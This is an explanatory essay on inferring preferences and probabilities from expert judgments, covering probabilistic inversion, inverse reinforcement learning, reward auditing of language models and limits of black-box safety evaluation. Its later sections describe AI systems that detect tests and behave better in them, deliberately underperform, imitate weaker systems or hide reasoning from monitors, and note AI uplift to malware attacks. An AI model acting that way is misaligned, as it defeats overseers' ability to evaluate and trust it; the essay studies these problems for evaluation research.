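If the decision isn't settled, the analyst can report bounds. Here b is between 0 and 1, so the review is worth between −0.4 and 0.6. Bounds add no assumptions about which pair is more likely, and a manager who knows the agent's record can combine them with that knowledge. They can also be too wide to be useful. Separate bounds on a and b would mislead, because a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1 would seem to allow (1, 1), which the overseers have ruled out. It is better to bound the quantity that the decision depends on.

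Decisions don't always require a full set of numbers. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) presents ways to elicit both the order of preference among options and the strength of those preferences, then uses them to choose between actions under severe uncertainty.

Averaging over a stated distribution always produces a decision, and it gives likely cases more weight than unlikely ones. If p is the probability that b is 1, the review is worth p − 0.4 on average. With the three backgrounds in the first table, this is 0.1, 0.35 and −0.15, so the decision depends on the background. The analyst should therefore report both the average and the fact that the decision changes at p = 0.4, so that a manager who disagrees with the background can still use the analysis.

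The background can come from records or from another round of questions. *Score-Based Density Estimation* (2025) is about recovering a person's beliefs from comparisons in which she says which of two possibilities is more likely. The method is meant to work with hundreds of such answers, and only for a few variables at once, because people can't realistically hold a joint belief about many.

Acting for the worst case makes most sense when mistakes are very damaging and nobody can defend a particular background. But "the worst case" can mean two things. If the company wants the highest guaranteed value, it should skip the review, since keeping the changes is worth 1 either way and a review might reduce that to 0.6. That seems an odd way to be cautious about hidden errors, and it happens because the agent did the most good in the same case in which it did harm. The company could instead minimise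 its *regret*, which is how much worse its choice turns out than the best option in hindsight. Skipping the review risks a regret of 0.6 and having one risks 0.4, so by this standard the company should have the review.

Worst-case reasoning still requires assumptions, because the analyst decides which values are possible. If a and b could each be as high as 3, (3, 2) would also fit, and skipping the review would risk a regret of 1.6.

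The remaining option is to ask another question. Suppose p is 0.5. Without a count of the changed entries, the company's best choice is the review, which is worth 0.1. With a count, the company would pay for the review only when it was needed, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the count is worth 0.2. The count's value peaks at 0.24, when p is 0.4. A company that decides by average payoff should therefore never pay more than 0.24 for a count, whatever its background.

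Lu (2015) uses regret to choose which questions to ask voters when the analyst knows only some of their preferences. Regret is the most social welfare the group could lose by picking the current choice instead of the true winner. The analyst asks only questions whose answers could reduce the regret, and can use past data to estimate which preferences are likely. However, the most useful question may be one that nobody can answer. Overseers need these methods because they cannot tell, for example, whether the agent has introduced an error.

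### Constraints and evidence

Probabilistic inversion can look like Bayesian updating, and the two agree in the accounts example. The overseers' certainty rules out seven of the nine pairs, and Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the other two so that they add up to 1.

The methods differ when the overseers are unsure. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that a − b is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0. Bayes' rule requires the analyst to have observed some event, but neither difference is certain. Diaconis and Zabell describe a similar problem in which a medical operation is performed three times and can succeed or fail each time, giving eight possible patterns of results. A colleague then mentions that another hospital performed the operation 100 times with 80 successes. This report is relevant, but it isn't an event among the eight patterns, so Bayes' rule does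 not directly apply. The analyst could build a larger model that included such reports, but would then need to know how likely each report was under each possible truth.

The usual rule for this situation is *Jeffrey conditionalisation*. If the probability of A changes to λ, the new probability of any other event B is

P_new(B) = λ P(B | A) + (1 − λ) P(B | not A)

As *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (2012) explains, this generalises ordinary conditioning, in which λ is always 0 or 1. It extends to more than two cases in the same way. In the accounts example with an even background, b is 1 in one of the two pairs with a difference of 1, and in one of the three pairs with a difference of 0. The new probability that b is 1 is therefore 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.48.

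Probabilistic inversion gives the same answer, because the closest solution keeps the background proportions within each compatible set. With several judged quantities, iterative proportional fitting applies Jeffrey's rule to each in turn.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the new information leaves the proportions within A, and within not-A, unchanged, a condition called *rigidity*. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) derive the main rules of Bayesian reasoning from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible, but they show that Jeffrey's rule follows from this principle only if one assumes rigidity from the start. The assumption can easily be false. If the overseers are 90 per cent sure that a − b is 1 because they noticed that the agent changed very little, their reason also suggests that b is 0. An analyst who records only the 90 per cent will miss this. It would help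 to ask overseers for their reasons, or to have them judge the number of changes as well.

The methods also treat repeated answers differently. Suppose the background gives a system a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, and an overseer says 80 per cent. Probabilistic inversion raises the probability to 80 per cent and leaves it there if a second overseer says the same, because the distribution already meets the requirement. A Bayesian who treated the two answers as independent evidence would multiply the odds by four each time, reaching 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The Bayesian result is reasonable if each overseer ran her own test. If both read the same test report, the second answer adds nothing and 80 per cent is better. The percentages alone don't show which happened, so the analyst has to find out how the overseers reached their views.

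### From rankings to a spread of weights

Probabilistic inversion can also recover people's values, which brings it close to reward learning. Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, used it to help the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and Environment set priorities among zoonoses, diseases that spread from animals to people. They asked experts to rank diseases, then inferred from the rankings how much weight the experts gave to nine attributes, such as mortality, economic damage and the chance that a disease would reach the Netherlands. The experts would have found it hard to state the weights directly, because the right weight for the speed of spread depends on whether it is measured in days or weeks.

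Kurowicka and colleagues invented 30 diseases by combining levels of the attributes at random, making sure that none was at least as bad as another on every attribute. Eleven experts put cards describing the diseases in order of severity, working through six overlapping groups of seven cards. The overlaps showed whether each expert ranked the repeated diseases consistently. Only one did so throughout, one reversed their order every time, and the rest had one or two inconsistencies. The experts agreed so little on the group with the least severe diseases that they could have been ranking at random, so the researchers dropped that group.

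The link model was a weighted sum:

S = B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + … + B₉X₉

X₁ to X₉ are a disease's attributes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and B₁ to B₉ are an expert's weights. Each expert could have different weights, so the aim was to recover a distribution over sets of weights. The judged quantities were the shares of experts who put each disease in each position. For instance, if six of the 11 experts ranked a disease sixth, weights drawn from the recovered distribution should rank it sixth about 55 per cent of the time.

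For the second group of diseases, the fitted distribution met all 35 requirements to within about 0.01. Kurowicka and colleagues then tried using fewer requirements and predicting the rest. They preferred a version with ten, which kept only the positions that at least three experts had chosen for a disease. In their table, a version with 30 requirements has lower errors on all three of their measures, although they say the version with ten did best on all three. The version with ten needs much less computation than the one with 30. It also had less than half the validation error of a version with nine requirements, which used only the top and bottom positions (1.69 against 3.61).

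The combined model for 27 diseases had 53 requirements and missed some of them by about 0.2. Economic damage from human illness had the highest average weight, at 0.62, followed by the chance of introduction at 0.56 and mortality at 0.52. Kurowicka and colleagues were surprised that economic damage ranked so high, and suggest that its correlation with mortality and with the speed of spread between people may explain the high weight.

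These averages need some caution. The weight on public perception of the risk was 0.20 in the combined model but 0.61 in the model fitted to the second group alone. The paper suggests that severe and mild diseases may need different models. But seven diseases can't determine nine weights even with exact scores, so some of the difference may come from the background. The published variances also imply standard deviations of about 0.3 for the three largest weights, about as wide as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The experts may disagree, or each expert's rankings may fit many different weights, and the recovered distribution doesn't separate the two.

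*Prioritizing emerging zoonoses in the Netherlands* (2010) eventually ranked pathogens on seven criteria, again weighted by a panel's preferences.

### Does the recovered spread predict anything?

Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, argue that researchers should estimate the distribution of values across a group's members rather than look for a single set of values for the whole group. They also complain that hardly anyone tests preference models on answers that weren't used to fit them.

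Their example described states of health by six criteria, including mobility, pain and anxiety, with three levels each. This gives 729 possible states and 265,356 pairs, far too many to ask about. They chose 17 states and asked 19 people, most with no professional experience of health care, to rank them in five overlapping groups of five. Thirteen of the 19 ranked the repeated states consistently.

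Neslo and Cooke considered using the compatible set directly, by finding all the weights that would produce each person's rankings, combining these sets across people, and spreading the probability evenly over the result. They decided against it because people contradict themselves, and then no weights fit their rankings, though iterative fitting can still find a compromise.

The model with six weights explained 89.6 per cent of the variation in how often people put each state in each position. It explained 96.4 per cent when Neslo and Cooke used only the 13 consistent people. Giving each state its own score, without using the criteria, explained 99.9 per cent. The rankings were therefore consistent with people having stable values, and the six-weight model's remaining misfit came from assuming that those values are weighted sums of the criteria.

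Those figures describe the fit to rankings that had been used to fit the model. To test its predictions, Neslo and Cooke fitted the model only to positions that more than 30 per cent of people had chosen for a state, then predicted the less popular ones. The individual predictions were poor, though about right on average, and separate scores for each state predicted better than the weighted sum. Without this test, the 96.4 per cent figure would have looked like strong support for the six weights. Neslo and Cooke call the validation "not overwhelming" and suspect that people took less care over the states they ranked lowest.

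Rankings give only an order, so the recovered gaps between states depend on the background distribution. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. If the background distribution makes both values independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the recovered averages are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so A seems twice as valuable as B. If it makes their square roots independent and uniform instead, the averages are 1/2 and 1/6, so A seems three times as valuable.

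Rankings and comparisons also leave open whether people disagree or answer inconsistently. The program Unibalance can fit the same comparisons with probabilistic inversion or with the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic rule used in reward learning, according to TU Delft's *Unibalance Help mathematical background* (2008). If 73 per cent of answers favour A over B, the logistic rule with a β of 1 implies that everyone values A more by 1 and that the other 27 per cent of answers are due to chance. Probabilistic inversion implies instead that 73 per cent of people value A more and nobody makes mistakes. The analyst could find out which is closer to the truth by asking the same people again, since those with firm preferences would repeat their answers.

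Experts can also rank options on behalf of someone they can't question. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013), experts rank targets by how attractive each would be to an attacker. The analyst then uses probabilistic inversion or a Bayesian method to derive a distribution over the weights the attacker gives to each attribute of a target. The paper also works out how the two methods are related.

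### Auditing a language model's reward

In *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, the analyst starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with each observed choice. The distribution usually narrows as choices accumulate. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, applied this approach to language models.

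They first trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which reward they were trying to recover. For each prompt, they took one short continuation from the trained model and one from the original model, and treated the trained model's continuation as preferred. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal features of the text. The prior for each weight was a normal distribution centered on zero, and the link model was the logistic rule. The seven models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

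The audit has three stages:

1. Infer a distribution over the weights.
2. Check how far to trust it. The analyst splits the data into five rounds, uses the result of each round as the prior for the next, and watches whether the distribution narrows. The analyst also looks for texts on which plausible rewards disagree.
3. Train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the outcome with training on the true reward.

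The average reward identified the preferred text 75.2 per cent of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3 per cent for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. When Bou and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

The best argument for keeping the whole distribution of plausible rewards comes from a test in which irrelevant marker words were inserted into some of the prompts. Three measures were compared on how well they distinguished the resulting texts from ordinary ones, using AUC, the chance that a marked text gets a higher score than an unmarked one (guessing gets 0.5). The toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.58, and the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.71. The variance of the inferred reward, which shows how much the plausible rewards disagree about a text, had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88.

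An average reward can be good enough for comparing ordinary texts and still fail when training pushes a model towards unusual ones. In Stage 3, Llama-3.2-1B trained on the average reward from the first round alone learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

Bou and colleagues also say that the five rounds effectively eliminate the ambiguity in the reward. Their evidence is the log-determinant, a logarithmic measure of the distribution's volume, which was −196 after one round and −897 after five, although accuracy hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features, so a fall of 701 means that the variance of a typical weight shrank by only about 29 per cent. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same result whether it used the data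 all at once or in five rounds, so the fall must come from extra data or from the approximate way they fitted the distribution, which included five times as many optimisation steps.

The approximation itself can make the distribution look too narrow, because it gives each weight its own variance and ignores correlations between them. In a version of the accounts example where a and b can be any numbers, suppose each starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst measures a − b with an error of 0.1. The standard deviation of b should still be about 0.71, since the analyst has learned only the difference. The best approximation of this kind puts it at 0.10, so it would wrongly appear that the data identify both numbers.

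Training on the inferred reward is a better test because it shows whether the remaining ambiguity matters for making a model less toxic. It can't show that the inferred reward is the model's true objective, since rewards that differ only on texts the models never produced would also pass. An auditor who didn't know the true reward could train a copy on the inferred one, but could compare the copy's behaviour only with that of the model under audit.

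## When the link model is wrong

A wrong link model can produce a single false value with a narrow margin of error, and more data then shrinks the margin around that value. This error is harder to detect than ambiguity, where the analyst can see that several values fit the judgments.

Suppose an overseer compares two answers to a medical question. Answer A is right but hesitant, and answer B is wrong but confident. She cares about correctness and not tone, so B's return is 1 lower than A's. But confident writing shifts her choices as much as 2 extra units of return would, so she prefers B with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(−1 + 2))), or 73 per cent. An analyst who applies the logistic rule with a β of 1 and doesn't know about this bias concludes that B's return is 1 higher than A's.

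If 73 of her first 100 choices favour B, the analyst's 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. With 10,000 choices in the same proportion, the interval narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04, but both intervals exclude the true difference of −1.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar case in a small grid world. A simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she sees a reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top, and she heads for the bottom. An analyst who assumes she is far-sighted will infer that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because otherwise a far-sighted person would have headed for the top. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the analyst knew how the simulated people were irrational, their irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

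### One choice, several explanations

The analyst could ask the overseer to compare two versions of the same answer, one hesitant and one confident. She would pick the confident one 88 per cent of the time, so tone affects her choices. But the analyst couldn't tell from this result whether she values a confident tone or is misled by it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The analyst observes only the behaviour, and several pairs can explain the overseer's choice between A and B equally well:

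| How she chooses | B's return minus A's | Chance that she picks B |
|---|---|---|
| By the logistic rule | +1 | 73% |
| By the logistic rule, with a lean of 2 towards confidence | −1 | 73% |
| By the logistic rule in reverse, favouring what she values less | −1 | 73% |
| Picks B 73% of the time, whatever the returns | Any number | 73% |

The third explanation is the first with both parts reversed. She is anti-rational and has the opposite values, and the two reversals cancel.

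Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help identify the reward function, because a planner can account for those too. If the analyst rules out no planners, then whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

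Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they argue that it doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. A program for any pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
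2. A program for the behaviour becomes a program for a useless pair if we add a few instructions. One such pair gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and has her always take the largest immediate reward. Useless pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Details like these make the program longer.
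4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't separate a person's values from their opposite.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair has the shortest program. They therefore limit their claim to languages in which the extra instructions are short. Counting running time as well as program length still doesn't favor the right pair.

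People nevertheless work out what others want every day. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to conclude that he was trying to lose and failed, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued. But a father playing chess with his young daughter may well be trying to lose, and he may fail. We tell the cases apart by their context and by what we assume people want in it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*. We can't get them from observation alone, but with a few of them, we may be able to learn the rest from data.

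One critic has replied that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files, since the physics of a disk doesn't determine which patterns count as a file. This fair point makes the result less alarming. People can find the files on a disk once they agree on what counts as a file, though they agree less about what counts as a mistake.

An analyst could try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties. Another proposal is to use language models, which have absorbed many normative assumptions from human text. GPT-3, an early language model, was prompted with a description of Kasparov making a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and it answered that he wanted to win. When the opponent was his young daughter, it answered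 that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

A more ambitious version would use the language model as the link model. The language model would predict what someone with a given aim would do, and the analyst would search for aims that predict the observed behaviour. Either way, the analyst would rely on assumptions that nobody has written down or checked. These assumptions are likely to work better in the ordinary situations that people write about than in a world that AI has radically changed.

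### Errors that do no harm

A link model doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the analyst's model predicts for a reward function R, and let g(R) be the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Suppose the analyst needs a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If f would deliver that when correct, then using it in place of g is harmless exactly when

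g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t is some change to the reward function that never alters the ranking. In other words, the demonstrator must behave just as the analyst's model would with a reward function that is equally good for the purpose. The analyst then recovers t(R), or something with the same ranking, instead of R.

An analyst who is wrong only about the level of noise still infers the right ranking. For example, if a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has a β of 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every inferred reward is twice the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the Boltzmann model, an error about β is the only kind that keeps the whole ranking right.

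A link model that assumes good but noisy choices can tolerate many errors if only the best policy matters, whereas one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. For the noisy model, the demonstrator must give every action some chance and take the best actions most often, but the other probabilities can be anything. An overseer who favours confident answers so strongly that she usually picks the worse one does not meet even this condition.

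An error in the discount factor is not harmless, however small it is. Suppose a noisy cat gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the garden and 0 for every step that ends indoors. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the analyst assumes 0.9 and infers the rewards in the last column:

| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 0 | 0 |
| Go out | 1 | −179 |
| Come in | 0 | 200 |
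| Stay in the garden | 1 | 21 |

The inferred rewards explain the cat's behaviour perfectly if its discount factor is 0.9. They are the true rewards plus potential shaping, with a potential of −200 in the garden, and at that discount factor the shaping can't be detected from behaviour. Under the inferred rewards, staying in the garden for ever is worth 21/0.1, or 210, and coming in for good is worth 200. But the cat's real discount factor is 0.89, which reduces the value of staying in the garden to 21/0.11, or about 191. The best plan under the inferred rewards is then to come in and never go out again.

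A robot trained on these rewards with the analyst's factor of 0.9 would still copy the cat, because the two mistakes cancel, but the analyst would be wrong about what the cat likes.

Skalse and Abate at first presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, but they later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are exactly opposite. An error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead. For example, an analyst who is slightly wrong about the chance of rain can infer very wrong rewards for wet and dry weather.

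They also prove that, under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a huge change in the inferred reward. If β is 1, an overseer picks B 50.25 per cent of the time when its return is 0.01 higher than A's, and 49.75 per cent of the time when it is 0.01 lower. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse which option appears to have the higher return. This hardly matters if she is nearly indifferent between them, but if β is really 0.001, their returns differ by 10.

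These are worst cases. An analyst who knew that no step could be worth more than 10 to the cat would reject a reward of 200 for coming in. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is among those that remain.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they show that a small error in a model of human behaviour can badly mislead an analyst. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers, but greatly overrates a very narrow range near 1. The range can be so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from what the analyst's model predicts. If the only choice the analyst sees falls inside it, the analyst will conclude that she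 prefers high numbers. They prove that a similar bias exists for any set of observations when actions vary continuously, but they think such cases are unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly where the observed choices are.

They then give a condition that keeps errors in proportion. Let d be the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and let D be the average relative information between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour that the model predicts for her true reward. If the log-probability of each choice, as a function of the reward, curves downwards at a rate of at least c, then with unlimited data

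d² ≤ 2D / c

The inferred reward is the one under which the model fits the data best. Because of the curvature, the true reward must fit worse by at least cd²/2 per choice. But the model with the true reward fits only D worse than a perfect description of her behaviour, and no model can fit better than that. So cd²/2 can't exceed D.

In the example with the confident answer, D is 0.462 and the curvature between −1 and 1 is at least 0.197, so the error can be at most about 2.2, and it is actually 2. If the overseer's lean towards confidence were 0.2 instead of 2, the error would be only 0.2, so a better model of the overseer would directly reduce the error.

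The condition fails if raising a reward makes an action less likely to be chosen and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted, were still learning the task or misjudged the effects of their actions. They also tested it on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers tried to infer where the pad was from how people flew. Their estimates improved steadily as they moved from a model of near-perfect play towards a copy of the players' own behaviour, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large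 error in the estimate. An analyst facing a new task wouldn't have such a copy, so the experiment shows the value of a better model more than how to get one.

This fits with the cat example because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the reward, and in each experiment they infer a single number, such as the position of the pad. That rules out a reward of 200 for coming in. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving it unclear how often the curvature condition holds. The guarantee can also be loose. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, Hong and colleagues' formula only limits D to about 3.6, nearly eight times its value in the example with the confident answer.

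### Warning signs

In probabilistic inversion, one sign that the link model may be wrong is that no distribution over the target can reproduce the judgments, as with the bacteria on the chicken-processing line.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstrator may behave in a way that the model can't produce with any reward function. For example, the Boltzmann model gives every action a nonzero probability, so a demonstrator who never takes a certain action contradicts it. But Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing action as rare, in which case the analyst would get no warning that the model is wrong.

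A good fit may be only weak evidence that the link model is right. If the analyst can choose any rewards, the Boltzmann model fits every policy that gives each action some chance, so no amount of such behaviour from one environment could count against it. The comparison between A and B has the same weakness, because its one unknown difference can be set to match any percentage. The plume equation's success is better evidence, because the equation has two unknowns and has to match widths at five distances, so it could easily have failed. Even so, an error that affects every judgment in the same way can go undetected in a demanding test. If all the experts overestimated every width by a fifth, the equation would fit just as well with a larger value of its parameter A.

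An analyst can test the link model by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the tone of an answer, and checking whether the judgments change. The analyst can also infer the reward separately from two environments. If no single reward function fits both, the model is wrong, even if it fits each environment perfectly when they are taken separately. Errors about what the overseer believed can show up similarly, as when two blocks of code with identical features got scores of 3 and −7.

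An analyst can usually get rid of a misfit by adding a free parameter to the model. Unless there is an independent reason for the parameter, this removes a sign that the model is wrong and may not correct the error.

### When the link runs through the AI system

Evaluators sometimes use an AI system's behaviour in tests to infer what it is aiming at. The link they usually rely on is the assumption that the system will behave in use as it does in tests. This assumption can fail because the system has come to rely on some accidental feature of the tests, or because it recognises tests and behaves better in them. Someone who sees only the tests may be unable to tell either case from a system that behaves well everywhere.

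Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a finite set of tests can't single out one explanation of a system's behaviour, given three assumptions:

- the evaluator sees the system in only a limited set of situations;
- the system's behaviour may depend on cues that it is in a test;
- at least two possible systems behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

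The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, so the theorem mainly shows what an evaluator has to rule out before trusting a test. To show that the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that the less a system can learn from its surroundings about whether it is being tested, the less its average behaviour can differ between tests and use. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, although a system could still cause a rare disaster in use even if its average behaviour differs little.

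*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers systems that misbehave only under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If each test meets the condition with probability ε, then m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. When ε is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 90 per cent for a thousand tests and 37 per cent for ten thousand. When every test misses the condition, a safe system and a dangerous one give identical results, so any estimate of the risk based on those results must be badly wrong for one of them.

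The evaluator's own perception is a further limit. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, points out that a system that notices more differences than its evaluator can act as if it noticed fewer, but one that notices fewer can't act as if it noticed more. Tests can therefore show that a system can tell two things apart, but not that it can't. For instance, a reviewer who can't recognise a certain kind of vulnerability can't use tests to find out whether an agent that writes such code recognises it.

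Mahran assumes that a system's responses depend only on what it perceives of the current input. To catch every shortfall, the evaluator would also have to try every relevant input. To imitate a weaker system perfectly, a stronger one would need to know how that system behaves and be able to reproduce it. The theorem shows that perfect imitation can exist, not that it is easy or that any real system does it. An imperfect imitator might make detectable mistakes, but these would show only that it differs from the weaker system, not that it is hiding anything.

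### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity may be able to tell apart systems that behave identically. If a probe, a tool that reads this activity, gives different readings for secure and insecure code, the model must represent some difference between them, even if its answers don't show it. If the readings are the same, the model may not represent the difference, or the probe may fail to detect it. Mahran also cites research in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed deliberate underperformance.

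Another source of evidence helps only if it picks up differences that the others miss. Suppose a system can control what it writes in its reasoning but not the system logs or the probe's readings. Mahran proves that it can use its reasoning to hide only what all the other sources miss, provided the evaluator checks the sources against each other.

Internal evidence needs its own link model, because someone has to say what a given pattern of activity means. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to good behaviour in general, not just in tests.

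Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two missing tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We could then infer what she wanted, as long as the variable labelled "cards" really stood for the cards.

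## Estimating the probability of harms no one can assess directly

Developers and governments want to know how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. No one can observe that probability, so analysts infer it from test results and whatever experts can judge.

### What clean tests show

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, and lower for any larger p. After 3,000 trials without a failure, analysts therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n trials without a failure, this limit is about 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

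"95 per cent confidence" does not mean a probability of 95 per cent. If an analyst starts out 90 per cent sure that the rate is 0.1 per cent and otherwise thinks it is zero, then after the clean run she should still see a 31 per cent chance that the rate is 0.1 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. If they consist of 100 repeats of each of 30 tasks, and the system always does the same thing on the same task, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit is about 10 per cent.

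Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If 1 per cent of real use happens under other conditions, the system might fail every time there, and its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent. More tests of the same kind could not lower that maximum below 1 per cent.

Nobody can run such trials for the worst harms. For example, no one would let criminals use an AI model to attack 3,000 hospitals in order to count how often they succeed.

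### Breaking a harm into steps

Risk analysts instead break the harm into steps that experts may be able to judge. For cyberattacks, a simple model is

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the success rates of its steps. Suppose 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50, 40 and 25 per cent. An attempt then succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so about 10 attacks succeed each year. If each does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate of the last step, the expected damage doubles to $20 million.

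Experts have to judge each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of all groups are skilled and complete every step, while the other half fail at all of them. An expert who considers each step separately will give each one a 50 per cent chance, which multiplies to 12.5 per cent for the whole attack. The right estimates are 50, 100 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 50 per cent, because any group that completes the first step must be skilled.

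SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to find out how AI changes such numbers. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), considered a single step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large company. The researchers told experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI. They then described five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

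They invited 20 experts, of whom seven stayed to the end, and later excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the final estimates of the five who answered for every puzzle:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
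| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The average for the hardest puzzle is 58 per cent, but nobody on the panel gave an estimate close to that.

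The two groups had the same information about the puzzles but disagreed about how the puzzles relate to attacks. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could supply it would help them a great deal. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems. The researchers recognise that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend experiments that directly measure how much a model helps people carry out a step.

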